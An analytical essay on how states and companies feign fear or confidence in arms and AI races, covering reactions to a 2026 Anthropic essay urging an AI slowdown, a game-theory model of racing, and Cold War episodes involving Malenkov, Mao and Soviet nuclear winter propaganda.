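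Global Times, another state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Its editorial accused Amodei of wanting to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The commerce ministry, in remarks that Stan quotes, said the essay was further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

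President Trump rejected the warnings the same day. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to keep America's lead, "because whoever wins AI wins". On his social network he wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and said only China was happy about it. TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* reproduces the post, in which he also mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

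On Tuesday Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. By Wednesday Global Times had quoted Chinese experts who said that the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused were both trying to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

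Ma's remark restates the premise that the sender would slow less than its rival. But the essay fits the argument for feigned fear poorly in another respect. Feigned fear is supposed to work by frightening the rival, whereas export controls work even if the rival is not frightened. If Amodei was exaggerating to slow China, he had to persuade Washington. The accusation that best fits the essay is therefore that an American company tried to alarm its own government into holding back a foreign competitor. Within two days, the president said publicly that he was not persuaded.

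### Whether a company can speak for a state

Amodei's essay was not professed fear in the sense used here, because no government issued it. The warnings came from company heads, while the accusations came from state media, two Chinese ministries and an American president. Stan wrote that the commerce ministry had treated a chief executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy.

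Beijing had some reasons to connect Anthropic with the US government. Testifying for the company the previous December, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Companies also help to make policy. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks on what she calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

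Relations between Anthropic and the administration were nevertheless bad. After Anthropic refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models, the White House had tried and failed to label the company a risk to the national security supply chain. The Commerce Department had also ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. If the warning was a deception by the American state, the president ruined it within two days by publicly saying that the alarm was a conspiracy and that it pleased China. His comments could have been part of the deception, but a simpler explanation is that he disagreed with Amodei.

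The working rule from the first section was to look for the belief that governs decisions requiring sacrifice. Amodei could not set export controls or national regulation, so his essay gave Beijing very little evidence about whether the American government was afraid. But he does help decide how fast Anthropic trains new models and how much it tests them. Private companies build the most advanced American AI, so a rival trying to predict how fast American AI will advance has good reason to listen to their heads, and should treat what they say as evidence about the companies.

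Sacks's remark also suggests why Amodei may have combined a slowdown with chip controls. Officials in Washington who feared China would not have listened to a plan that let it catch up. American readers may have needed the passages that looked most like bad faith in Beijing before they would consider the rest. This is only a guess about his motives, but he had wanted the controls for some time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* describes a July 2026 post in which he asked for a ban on chip sales and large-scale distillation, mainly because authoritarian governments might use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. The September essay combined this old demand with a newer fear about losing control of AI.

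### The inference from benefit to insincerity

Many of the accusations that week rested on the inference that the people giving the warnings did not believe them, because they would gain if others did. Critics easily found such gains. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese open-source models, which developers can download and adapt. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company's policy importance and valuation rise when people come to see AI as decisive for national security. Both spoke to Global Times, and People's Daily Online carried their comments. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly complained that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic.

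Even if these gains were all real, they are weak evidence of what Amodei believed. Suppose an observer in Beijing thinks, before reading the essay, that there is a 30% chance that the American executives are truly frightened. If a warning brought them no benefit, only frightened executives would issue one, and the observer could conclude from the essay that they were frightened. But if a warning brings a large benefit, unworried executives will issue one too, so the essay is not evidence of fear and the estimate stays at 30%. Learning about the benefit gives the observer no reason to go below 30% unless frightened executives are less likely to speak up than unworried ones.

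States that sincerely warn of AI catastrophe often gain a great deal from being believed. In the two-state model, a frightened state gains about twice as much as an unafraid one when a frightened rival believes its warning. Anyone who took a large benefit as a sign of insincerity would therefore suspect the sincere state.

It is easy to argue that almost anyone benefits from warnings about AI. China Daily thought the alarm served American dominance, while Trump thought only China was happy about it. If accusers can name different winners from the same statement, the fact that someone benefits is weak evidence of who is lying.

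A famous American example has the same fault. In November 2012 Trump, then a businessman, wrote on Twitter that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. He later said that he had been joking. China might well have gained if American factories had paid to cut their emissions and Chinese ones had not. But the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and American government scientists had measured the warming, so even an American who distrusted everything Beijing said had no reason to doubt that it was real. Outsiders cannot check the danger from AI as easily, because the companies hold most of the test results.

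China's own warnings about AI also weakened the accusation that the fear was feigned. On the day of the editorials, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework that warned of the same recursive self-improvement Amodei had described, and Global Times itself argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. If Chinese officials thought the danger was real, they had less reason to think that the engineers working closest to it were pretending. The accusers' stronger complaint was that the remedy would restrict China and preserve an American lead.

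### Evidence that would separate the two

Four days after its editorial, Global Times tried a better argument. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reasoned that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act accordingly, and that Anthropic had not. It listed the company's recent purchases of computing power, including a $35 billion deal with Lambda, a $45 billion deal with Nscale and commitments of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. It also noted that the essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a public share sale.

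To judge whether a company's professed fear is sincere, its conduct is better evidence than whether it benefits. But a frightened company that expects its rivals to race may spend as heavily as an unworried one, and so may a frightened government. Anthropic had described its own position similarly. Analysts at Fudan University read an earlier report from the company as offering to pause only if leading laboratories in several countries paused together and could verify it. Nobody had yet accepted that offer, so Anthropic's spending does not show that it was unworried.

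The vagueness of such a condition matters more. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. She found that nobody had a clear answer and that in practice the larger the lead, the better. Executives who promise to slow down once the lead is big enough, but don't say how big, can delay indefinitely without breaking their word. If Amodei had named a figure, Beijing and Washington could both have held him to it.

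An observer can also separate the parts of a proposal that would burden the proposer from those that would not. Tighter chip controls would burden Anthropic very little, because it does not sell chips and its competitors would bear the restrictions. Amodei's support for them is consistent with fear, but an unworried executive would support them too. Admitting outside evaluators exposes the company's own mistakes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and claimed that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The claim about revenue is his own account. The evaluators are somewhat better evidence of fear, though they would check the company's safety practices and would not by themselves slow it down.

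Private records could reveal more than public conduct about whether fear is feigned. Internal messages in which Anthropic's leaders dismissed the danger while warning the public about it would be strong evidence that they were feigning fear. If they were as worried in private as in public, there would be much less reason for suspicion. Rivals seldom see such records, but a departing employee can reveal some of what they contain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had warned publicly about the speed of development four days before the essay appeared. His warning shows that alarm inside the company extended beyond people with shares to sell to the public, though it does not show what Amodei thought.

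Beijing could also have tested the Americans by proposing that both sides slow down by a similar amount, with no new chip controls and the gap between them roughly unchanged. Executives who only wanted a wider lead would have had no reason to accept. But a refusal would not have proved that they were pretending, because Amodei also feared what an authoritarian government would do with more powerful AI and might have refused for that reason alone.

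## Feigning confidence to deter a rival

The accusations of September 2026 rested on the assumption that looking alarmed is useful in an AI race. A frightened government can also have reasons to look calm. Feigned confidence can deter a rival that would rather stop than race against an opponent that will never stop.

### Why a frightened state would hide its fear

Two states that both fear a reckless AI race may each be willing to drop out if the other seems certain to continue. Each therefore wants to seem certain to continue, so that the other drops out.

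Appearing calm also makes threats more credible. A government may warn that it will match any rival that speeds up, but a rival will doubt the warning if it knows the government expects a two-way race to end badly.

A government may also worry that a rival will exploit any sign of fear. In September 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and American officials hoped this would make the Soviet Union more willing to compromise over the postwar settlement. Stalin instead took a harder line, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin feared seeming weak and inviting further pressure. The bomb made him more cautious about war but less willing to make concessions.

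Governments also hide fear from their own people. Engineers may leave a project that their minister calls dangerous, investors may take their money elsewhere, and citizens may see no point in resisting an enemy if everyone will die anyway. Soviet leaders made that last argument in 1955, when they punished a colleague for speaking too frankly about nuclear war.

### When the rivalry is the main danger

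In the two-state model, senders gained nothing by looking confident, because a state that raced alone still faced 80% of the danger. Suppose instead it faces only 30%, or 0.3*p*. Most of the danger now comes from both states racing, perhaps because two hurried laboratories skip safety tests that a laboratory without a competitor would have time to run.

A state that races alone now expects 100 × (1 − 0.3*p*) − 300 × 0.3*p*, or 100 − 120*p*. A state that slows alone expects −90*p*. The other two payoffs stay the same. For a frightened state, which estimates *p* at 0.3, the change looks like this:

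| Outcome for the frightened state | Lone racer faces 0.8*p* | Lone racer faces 0.3*p* |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 64 |
| Both slow | 50 | 50 |
| It slows alone | −72 | −27 |
| Both race | −55 | −55 |

In the new version, the frightened state does better by doing the opposite of its rival. If the rival slows, the frightened state gets 64 by racing and 50 by slowing. If the rival races, the frightened state gets −27 by slowing and −55 by racing, so it slows when it expects the rival to race regardless. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. An unafraid state, which estimates *p* at 0.05, still races whatever its rival does.

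Suppose again that the receiver is frightened and does not know whether the sender is too. If *r* is the probability that the sender will race, the receiver expects −27*r* + 50(1 − *r*) from slowing and −55*r* + 64(1 − *r*) from racing, so slowing is better if *r* is greater than one third. A receiver that puts the chance at 20% will race, but it would slow if a confident speech convinced it that the sender was unafraid.

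Both types of sender would like to convince the receiver that they are unafraid. Racing alone would give an unafraid sender 94, instead of 32.5 if both states raced, and a frightened sender 64, instead of −27 if it backed down. Both types therefore profess confidence, so the receiver learns nothing from hearing it.

An admission of fear would be easier to believe than a claim of confidence, because an unafraid state that pretended to be frightened would encourage its rival to race, and would get a payoff of 32.5 when it might have had 94. But a frightened state that admitted its fear would also encourage its rival to race, and would get −27, so it has good reason to keep quiet.

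Which pretence helps the sender therefore depends on how much of the danger a lone racer faces. Feigned fear helps when anyone's advanced AI is dangerous, and feigned confidence helps when the danger comes from the rivalry itself. In the model, with a frightened receiver at *p* = 0.3, the receiver copies its rival if a lone racer faces more than about 61% of the danger, so the sender wants to look frightened. If a lone racer faces less than about 42%, the receiver does the opposite of its rival, so the sender wants to look unafraid. Between those figures, the receiver slows down regardless of what it expects the sender to do, so neither pretence changes its behaviour. Nobody has measured the real share for AI, and two governments could easily estimate it differently.

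### Malenkov's warning and retraction

The Soviet Union tested its first transportable hydrogen bomb in August 1953, five months after Stalin died. Three men now dominated the leadership: Georgy Malenkov, the head of government; Nikita Khrushchev, who ran the Communist Party; and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Party doctrine held that a third world war would destroy capitalism and leave socialism victorious.

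On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was three times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout forced the evacuation of nearby atolls and killed a Japanese fisherman. On 12 March, the day after news of the evacuations broke, Malenkov said in an election speech that a new world war would mean "the destruction of world civilization" (translated in Goure 1985, *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*). TIME's *The Cold War* pointed out that Soviet leaders, including Malenkov, had until then always told Russians that only the capitalist system would perish. On the same day another Soviet leader, Anastas Mikoyan, repeated the familiar line that Soviet nuclear weapons deterred aggressors.

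Soviet physicists were secretly giving their leaders a similar warning. "Nuclear Weapons after Stalin's Death", by Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok (Wilson Center, *Cold War International History Project Bulletin*, 1994), describes the episode. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, and three senior colleagues drafted a paper on the danger of atomic war. They wrote that defence against the new weapons was practically impossible, and that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible over the whole globe. They concluded that mankind faced "an enormous threat of the termination of all life on Earth". On 1 April the minister in charge of the project sent the paper to Khrushchev, with copies to Malenkov and Molotov.

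The paper also had a propaganda purpose. Much of it attacked President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan for sharing nuclear materials, and the minister suggested publishing it under the names of scientists who were well known abroad and unconnected with the weapons. But a reply to Eisenhower did not need to claim that war could end all life, a claim that contradicted party doctrine. The authors had also built the weapons they described, so the paper is good evidence of what the country's best-informed people thought.

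Smirnov and Zubok think Malenkov had probably heard the physicists' conclusions before his speech. The physicists' draft refers to a second American test, on 27 March, so they must have finished it after the speech. It is plausible but unproven that the physicists influenced him.

Someone, presumably Khrushchev, Molotov or both, vetoed the article. The two men also criticised Malenkov sharply at a meeting of the party's Central Committee in April. On 27 April Malenkov declared in public that any atomic attack by the West would be "crushed by the same weapons" and would lead to the "collapse of the capitalist social system". He had warned of the end of civilisation only a little over six weeks earlier, and it is hard to believe that he had changed his mind. His retraction is the clearest instance of feigned confidence in the whole affair, though he was trying to save his career and gave little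 thought to deceiving Washington.

Malenkov's rivals used the speech against him again on 31 January 1955, at a closed meeting of the Central Committee. In the transcript, the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Khrushchev recalls fearing in 1953 that if Winston Churchill came to Moscow for talks, Malenkov "would get frightened and surrender". He also thought the Americans were sending visitors to find out whether the Soviet leaders were nervous. Molotov complained that even Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian communists, was now repeating the line about the end of civilisation. He asked why they should build socialism if everyone was going to die in a war, and said it would be better to hand out coffins now.

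On 8 February Khrushchev read the Central Committee's verdict to party members in the Soviet parliament. According to the Wilson Center's *[Uncorrected] Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), the committee held that Malenkov's statement encouraged people to do nothing and helped enemies who relied on "atomic blackmail". Khrushchev added that such a phrase "cannot mobilize but demobilize people". Malenkov lost his post that month. In March the party journal *Kommunist*, quoted by Goure, objected on different grounds, arguing that people who believed atomic war would be suicide for whoever started it would assume that no enemy would dare, and would become less vigilant.

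These reasons for suppressing talk of catastrophe applied whether or not the danger was real, and Khrushchev and the committee gave them to fellow communists rather than to foreigners. They do not prove that Khrushchev was afraid. But the physicists' paper had gone to him weeks before Malenkov's retraction, and in July 1955, five months after Malenkov's fall, he took part in a summit in Geneva where the Soviet side sounded much like Malenkov. The defence minister, Marshal Georgi Zhukov, met Eisenhower with only a Soviet interpreter present. He said that he personally favoured getting rid of atomic and hydrogen weapons, and asked Eisenhower to imagine what several hundred bombs on each side would do to the atmosphere.

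Smirnov and Zubok have no doubt that Zhukov spoke with Khrushchev's consent, and conclude that Khrushchev shared the view he had condemned. They cannot tell whether he condemned it to discredit a rival or out of loyalty to doctrine. Molotov may well have been sincere, since he scorned the danger even behind closed doors. American intelligence officers reading *Pravda*, the party newspaper, would have seen a single confident line, though probably only some of the leaders shared that confidence.

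### Mao and the paper tiger

In 1946 the Chinese communist leader Mao Zedong told an American journalist, Anna Louise Strong, that the atomic bomb was a paper tiger, something that looks fierce but is harmless. On 18 November 1957, he told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half (Mao, 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). "Of course, this is very scary," he said, but even the loss of half would not be so bad, because imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within a century. He said he had argued the point with the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who was more pessimistic.

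There are good reasons to think Mao meant what he said. He had made the same argument to Nehru in 1954, in a conversation rather than a speech to allies. He also told the Moscow conference that the Chinese leadership had discussed the worst case several times. In January 1965 he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that he still did not believe the bomb would destroy all mankind, citing reports that American researchers had found mice, fish and birds thriving on the Bikini islands years after nuclear tests there. Nehru had been sure that nobody could survive a nuclear war. Mao could sincerely have disagreed without thinking such a war would be tolerable.

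There are also good reasons to doubt Mao's composure. China had no nuclear weapons in 1957, only grenades, as he put it, and had to rely on the Soviet Union. A weak state gains a lot if a nuclear rival thinks threats against it will have no effect. Mao was also trying to encourage delegates who, he complained, still believed that the Americans were strong. In the same speech he said that the communist countries needed fifteen years of peace, which would be an odd priority if he were calm about war. In Snow's *Interview with Mao*, he called "paper tiger" just a way of talking and agreed that the bomb could kill people. Asked whether nuclear war was a good thing, he replied that it certainly was not, and that anyone who had to fight should use conventional weapons.

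The version Mao revised, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957), omits the remark that the prospect was scary, adds a statement that the Chinese desire peace, and turns Nehru into an unnamed foreign statesman. Someone feigning confidence would naturally delete an admission of fear. But the unedited text comes from the Russian record of an interpreter's translation, so the admission may be the interpreter's wording. The two versions nearly contradict each other at one point. In the interpreter's, Mao sees nothing bad in fearing war every day, while in his own he asks what people who fear war every day will do when it comes.

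The interview with Snow is no more reliable as evidence of what Mao believed. China had tested its first atomic bomb three months earlier, and Mao told Snow he feared his reputation was against him. Fear of a new nuclear power that seemed indifferent to mass death might have led other states to attack it, so Mao had reason to sound moderate in 1965, just as he had reason to sound calm in 1957. He most likely believed humanity would survive a nuclear war and exaggerated how little the losses troubled him. He told the Moscow conference that communists should despise their enemies strategically but take them seriously tactically, advice that allows a leader to sound fearless while preparing carefully.

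His remarks also suggest how a state can seem unafraid without denying the danger. In the model, each state loses 300 in a catastrophe. Suppose that a state agrees that *p* is 0.3 but says that it would lose only 100. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.3*p* when only one state races, then on those figures this state expects 5 if both race and −9 if it slows alone, so it would race even against a rival that is sure to race. A rival with its own laboratories can judge how dangerous the technology is, but it has far less evidence about how much another country's leader would mind the deaths.

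### What gives feigned confidence away

A government that feigns confidence about AI can keep building it without contradicting itself, whereas one that calls AI catastrophic while building it risks revealing that its fear is feigned. Feigned confidence also requires no evidence. A minister has to point to a test result or an accident to sound convincingly alarmed, but can sound calm just by keeping the result secret.

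Events rarely expose the pretence either. If a state racing alone faces a catastrophe risk of 0.3*p* and *p* is 0.3, it avoids catastrophe 91% of the time. Its confidence then looks justified, even if its leaders were terrified throughout.

Frightened governments leave private evidence of their fear, because they commission studies and plan for emergencies. In an AI race, a rival might learn more from a leaked plan for shutting down data centres than from public speeches. The physicists' paper of 1954 was evidence of this kind, and it stayed in the party's archives for decades. If American intelligence had obtained a copy that April, it would have known that the builders of the Soviet bombs had warned Soviet leaders of extinction, but it would still have had to guess whether the leaders believed them.

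Records of closed meetings need careful reading because the speakers may be performing there too. In January 1955 Khrushchev and Molotov were addressing the committee whose support they needed to bring Malenkov down, and a leader who admitted fear to that committee would also have been brought down.

Zhukov's talk with Eisenhower is better evidence of fear. The official line helped the Soviet Union look unafraid, and Zhukov departed from it when speaking to the foreigner with the most reason to exploit the admission. Private briefings between rivals can therefore reveal fear that speeches hide. They can also mislead, because a government that wants its rival to slow down may claim a fear it does not have. Zhukov's support for abolishing nuclear weapons was open to that suspicion, since the United States had more of them to give up.

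### Two frightened states that both look calm

Feigning confidence is most dangerous when both sides do it and each believes the other. If a lone racer faces a risk of 0.8*p*, as in the original model, two frightened states that each think the other is unafraid will both race, and each will get a payoff of −55.

If a lone racer faces only 0.3*p*, the same mistake does no harm. Each state expects the other to race, so both back down and get 50 each. But if each state thinks its own bluff has worked, it expects its rival to back down, so both race and get −55 each.

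The two states may also disagree about where the danger lies. A state that thinks the danger comes from the rivalry will feign confidence to make its rival yield. But if the rival thinks advanced AI is dangerous no matter who builds it, it sees little safety in yielding and races too, so the bluff starts the race that the sender wanted its rival to abandon.

At Geneva in 1955 the nuclear powers reduced this kind of misunderstanding. Eisenhower was already convinced that the Soviet leaders did not want war, but he took care to make sure they understood what a war would do. At dinner he told them that a country that used the new weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". Khrushchev recalled that he went home encouraged because he realised that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them". Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s it was common knowledge among these leaders that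 nuclear war was unacceptable, meaning that each knew it, knew that the others knew it, and knew that the others knew that he knew.

This knowledge did not stop Khrushchev from making threats. In November 1956, after Britain and France invaded Egypt, Moscow reminded both governments that Soviet rockets could reach them. Mikoyan boasted at a closed party meeting the following June that the warning had decided Egypt's fate. Geneva may have taught Khrushchev that war was unthinkable for both sides and that a frightened opponent might back down first.

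## Soviet warnings of nuclear winter in the 1980s

In 1983 the Soviet leadership encouraged its scientists to warn foreigners that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would darken and freeze the planet, and that perhaps nobody would survive. In 1954 it had forced Malenkov to retract a less detailed warning that nuclear war would destroy civilisation. American analysts compared what Moscow said with what it was preparing for to try to judge whether it was frightened.

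### A Western hypothesis and its Soviet confirmation

In 1982 Paul Crutzen, a chemist at the Max Planck Institute in Mainz, and John Birks of the University of Colorado published an article in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. They calculated that fires in cities and forests after a nuclear war could produce enough smoke to block 50 to 99 percent of sunlight. On 23 December 1983 *Science* published a fuller study by five American scientists, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. They called the effect "nuclear winter", and their study became known as TTAPS, after their initials.

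In the main TTAPS scenario, the two sides explode 5,000 megatons and the fires put 225 million tons of smoke into the air. According to the summary in the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), sunlight in the northern mid-latitudes falls by more than 95 percent for over a week, and freezing temperatures last for about three months. TTAPS also found that as little as 100 megatons could have large effects on the climate if the bombs fell on cities.

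Soviet scientists joined the research before the TTAPS study appeared. Vladimir Aleksandrov, of the Computing Center of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, attended an April 1983 meeting in Massachusetts where the TTAPS group showed its draft to reviewers. In August he and Georgi Stenchikov presented a computer simulation at a seminar in Sicily. Georgi Golitsyn, who studied dust storms on Mars, built a simpler model with Alexander Ginzburg. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, organised much of the effort and publicised it abroad. Sagan then thanked Aleksandrov, Golitsyn, Velikhov and a fourth Soviet colleague in *Foreign Affairs* for "independent confirmation" of a probable climatic catastrophe.

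The confirmation was much less independent than it sounded. Leon Goure, an analyst at the defence contractor Science Applications International Corporation, examined the Soviet papers in a June 1985 study funded by the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the US Defense Department. Goure found that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had adapted an American model of the atmosphere that the RAND Corporation published in 1971, and had taken their figures for smoke and dust from Western studies. They acknowledged this in their paper. Golitsyn and Ginzburg also used Crutzen and Birks's estimates of the fires. When Goure asked Velikhov in Sicily why the Soviets did not supply their own data, Velikhov replied, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way."

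Aleksandrov's model used the same smoke estimates as TTAPS, so its similar results did not show that those estimates were correct. The amount of smoke was the main uncertainty. His model did provide some evidence about how the atmosphere would respond to a given amount of smoke, because it simulated the atmosphere in three dimensions, whereas TTAPS treated it as a single vertical column. In 1984 he also let the winds carry the smoke.

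Aleksandrov and Stenchikov also mistakenly treated dust, which mostly scatters sunlight, as though it absorbed sunlight like smoke. *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure 1986) cites an American scientist's estimate that this was equivalent to putting about 1,000 million tons of smoke into the air instead of 225 million. Western scientists pointed out the error, but the Soviet team did not publish a correction until 1985, when Stenchikov and an East German colleague found milder effects. The correction was published in English, and later Soviet writing on nuclear winter ignored it and kept citing the 1983 results.

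### The American assessment of December 1984

In December 1984, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department's intelligence staff completed a secret joint assessment of the Soviet position on nuclear winter. They did not try to judge whether the hypothesis was correct. Most of their information came from scientists and diplomats, and they also questioned a Soviet scientist who had recently defected.

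The analysts reported "a wide difference in what Soviet officials say publicly" and what they believed in private. Officials publicly described the effects as certain and severe, while Soviet scientists privately admitted that there were large uncertainties and that mistakes in their own work had made the results look worse. Aleksandrov nevertheless told a Soviet press agency in April 1984 that a nuclear war of any size would mean "either the disappearance of the human race or its degradation" to below the prehistoric level.

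According to the analysts, the campaign was directed mainly at Western scientists, who might persuade the public, and then their governments, that the American arsenal was too large. Aleksandrov testified before a congressional subcommittee. Between August and October 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreigners discussed nuclear winter about once a week. Delegates to some international conferences found on arrival that the Soviet organisers had already drafted the final report. The political purpose was hardly a secret. Goure quotes a May 1983 speech in which Boris Ponomarev, a secretary of the party's Central Committee, told scientists to publicise the consequences of nuclear war and expose the American policies he blamed for the danger.

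The analysts expected no change in Soviet nuclear forces from the research alone, because they thought the scientific evidence was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders saw no sign that the United States was changing its own forces in response.

They also conceded that they did not know what the leaders privately thought. Velikhov said he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the General Staff, but nobody in Washington knew how those men had reacted. The evidence for a gap between public and private views came from scientists, and it showed only that they were less certain than they claimed. A scientist who thinks the smoke may be a third of the published figure can still fear its effects.

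The analysts' best guess was that Soviet leaders expected a nuclear war to bring cold and darkness to some regions without ending life on earth. If so, the leaders were somewhat afraid, but their campaign professed more fear than they felt. They may have had more to fear than the Americans because, according to the CIA assessment, the prevailing winds would carry smoke from the United States and Europe to the Soviet Union faster than they would carry Soviet smoke to America.

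Some of the analysts' judgments were open to dispute. They described the Soviet research as derived almost entirely from American ideas, data and models, but acknowledged in a footnote that some Western scientists considered it original and useful. Their agencies and Goure's sponsor also served a government that was modernising its nuclear forces despite opposition from many of the scientists the Soviets were courting. That is a reason to check the analysts' claims, but it does not make them wrong. Readers can confirm the origin of Aleksandrov's model from his references, but Moscow's reasons for promoting the results are much harder to confirm.

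### Comparing the warnings with Soviet preparations

Goure and the intelligence analysts reasoned that a government that believed in nuclear winter would prepare for it. They looked for signs of preparation in several places and found few, but each missing sign can be explained even if Soviet leaders were concerned.

| Where they looked | What they found | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
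| Nuclear forces | The build-up continued, and military doctrine did not change | Moscow wanted to deter a rival that was keeping its own weapons |
| Research | Aleksandrov's team had some 20 mathematicians and computer scientists and, he told Goure, no meteorologist | The armed forces may have had a secret programme |
| Data | Soviet scientists did not supply the measurements from nuclear tests and large fires that Sagan had requested | Moscow kept most military data secret |
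| Civil defence | Training and shelter-building continued, and the manuals ignored nuclear winter | Leaders did not want citizens to think that protection was pointless |
| Soviet media | Foreigners heard far more about nuclear winter than Soviet citizens did | Leaders did not want to frighten their own people |

Sagan had asked for the measurements during a live television discussion between scientists in Washington and Moscow on 1 November 1983. He also asked which kinds of nuclear war the Soviets thought most likely. After "a tense pause" one Soviet scientist said that the dialogue should continue, and another suggested working together on the models. The Soviets never supplied the measurements. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* adds that higher officials had apparently vetoed joint experiments with fires. An alarmed government would benefit from better forecasts, so withholding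 the data looks suspicious, but the Soviet government would have been reluctant to hand over nuclear test data on any subject.

The missiles are the weakest evidence in the table. Someone who believes that nuclear war would be suicidal may still want nuclear weapons to prevent one. The analysts observed that the United States also continued its strategic programmes, so a Soviet observer using the same test could have wrongly concluded that the American scientists were not frightened either. Those scientists did not decide how many missiles their country built. The Soviet scientists who gave the warnings also had little control over their country's forces, although they belonged to a state that did.

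The civil defence instructions show how a leadership might want foreigners to be more frightened than its own citizens. A July 1984 directive quoted by Goure praises Soviet scientists for telling the world about the consequences of nuclear war, but warns instructors at home that such knowledge must not "morally disarm our people". This looks like propaganda, but a sincerely frightened Soviet leadership would probably have written the same thing. The party had criticised Malenkov's warning on the same grounds thirty years earlier.

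The most useful indicator the analysts proposed was a substantial increase in food stockpiles, which they suggested might be an early sign that the hypothesis was influencing senior Soviet leaders. Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of basic survival, the period when radioactive fallout would be the main danger. A nuclear winter would ruin harvests, so planners who expected one would have to think about surviving for about a year.

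Grain stockpiles are a better guide to sincerity than missiles because a frightened government would want them whatever its rival did, and storing grain does not weaken deterrence. But a government might also store grain because of poor harvests, or because it intended to fight and win a nuclear war. The test would also miss some sincere believers. Nikita Moiseyev, the Computing Center's deputy director, wrote that an exchange of 100 to 150 megatons would be enough to end life on earth, and anyone sure of that would have had no reason to store grain. Stockpiling would have suggested belief in a less extreme danger than the propaganda described.

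The two-state model shows why finding preparations should usually change an observer's mind more than failing to find them. Suppose a frightened receiver thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is frightened too, and it will slow only if that estimate reaches 27%. Suppose it also thinks that a frightened government has a 30% chance of making some visible emergency preparation, and an unafraid one a 5% chance. If it sees the preparation, its estimate rises to 60%, and it slows. If it looks and sees nothing, its estimate falls only to about 16%.

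Goure and the analysts had mostly seen nothing. Five such absences would lower the estimate to about 5%, but only if each was independent evidence. Secrecy alone could explain both the missing data and the apparent lack of military research, and a wish to keep up morale could explain both the civil defence manuals and the sparse domestic press coverage. The table therefore has fewer independent clues than rows.

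The analysts' second proposed indicator was greater involvement by Hydromet, the state weather service. Most Soviet climate research would normally have belonged there, and they thought a larger role for it would suggest more serious interest. Its head, Yuri Izrael, published a paper on nuclear war and the atmosphere in 1985, but Goure found nothing new in it. By 1986 Goure still saw no effect of the hypothesis on Soviet civil defence or military strategy. He concluded that Moscow treated it mainly as a propaganda opportunity, though he accepted that some Soviet scientists were seriously concerned. The evidence supports both parts of that conclusion better than it supports any claim about what the leaders believed.

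### The claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter

A much stronger accusation appeared in 2008 in *Comrade J*, the American journalist Pete Earley's book about Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in New York in 2000. Tretyakov said that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had invented the idea of nuclear winter to stop the United States from deploying Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. He said the KGB spread a false scientific report from the Soviet Academy among peace groups and environmentalists, and that the material reached the journal *Ambio*.

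Documents from the time suggest that the TTAPS study did not need Soviet information. It grew out of research on Mars, where American spacecraft had observed in the early 1970s that dust storms warmed the upper atmosphere and cooled the ground. In 1981 the American group decided to apply what it had learned to nuclear war, and it added smoke to its analysis after Crutzen and Birks drew attention to burning cities.

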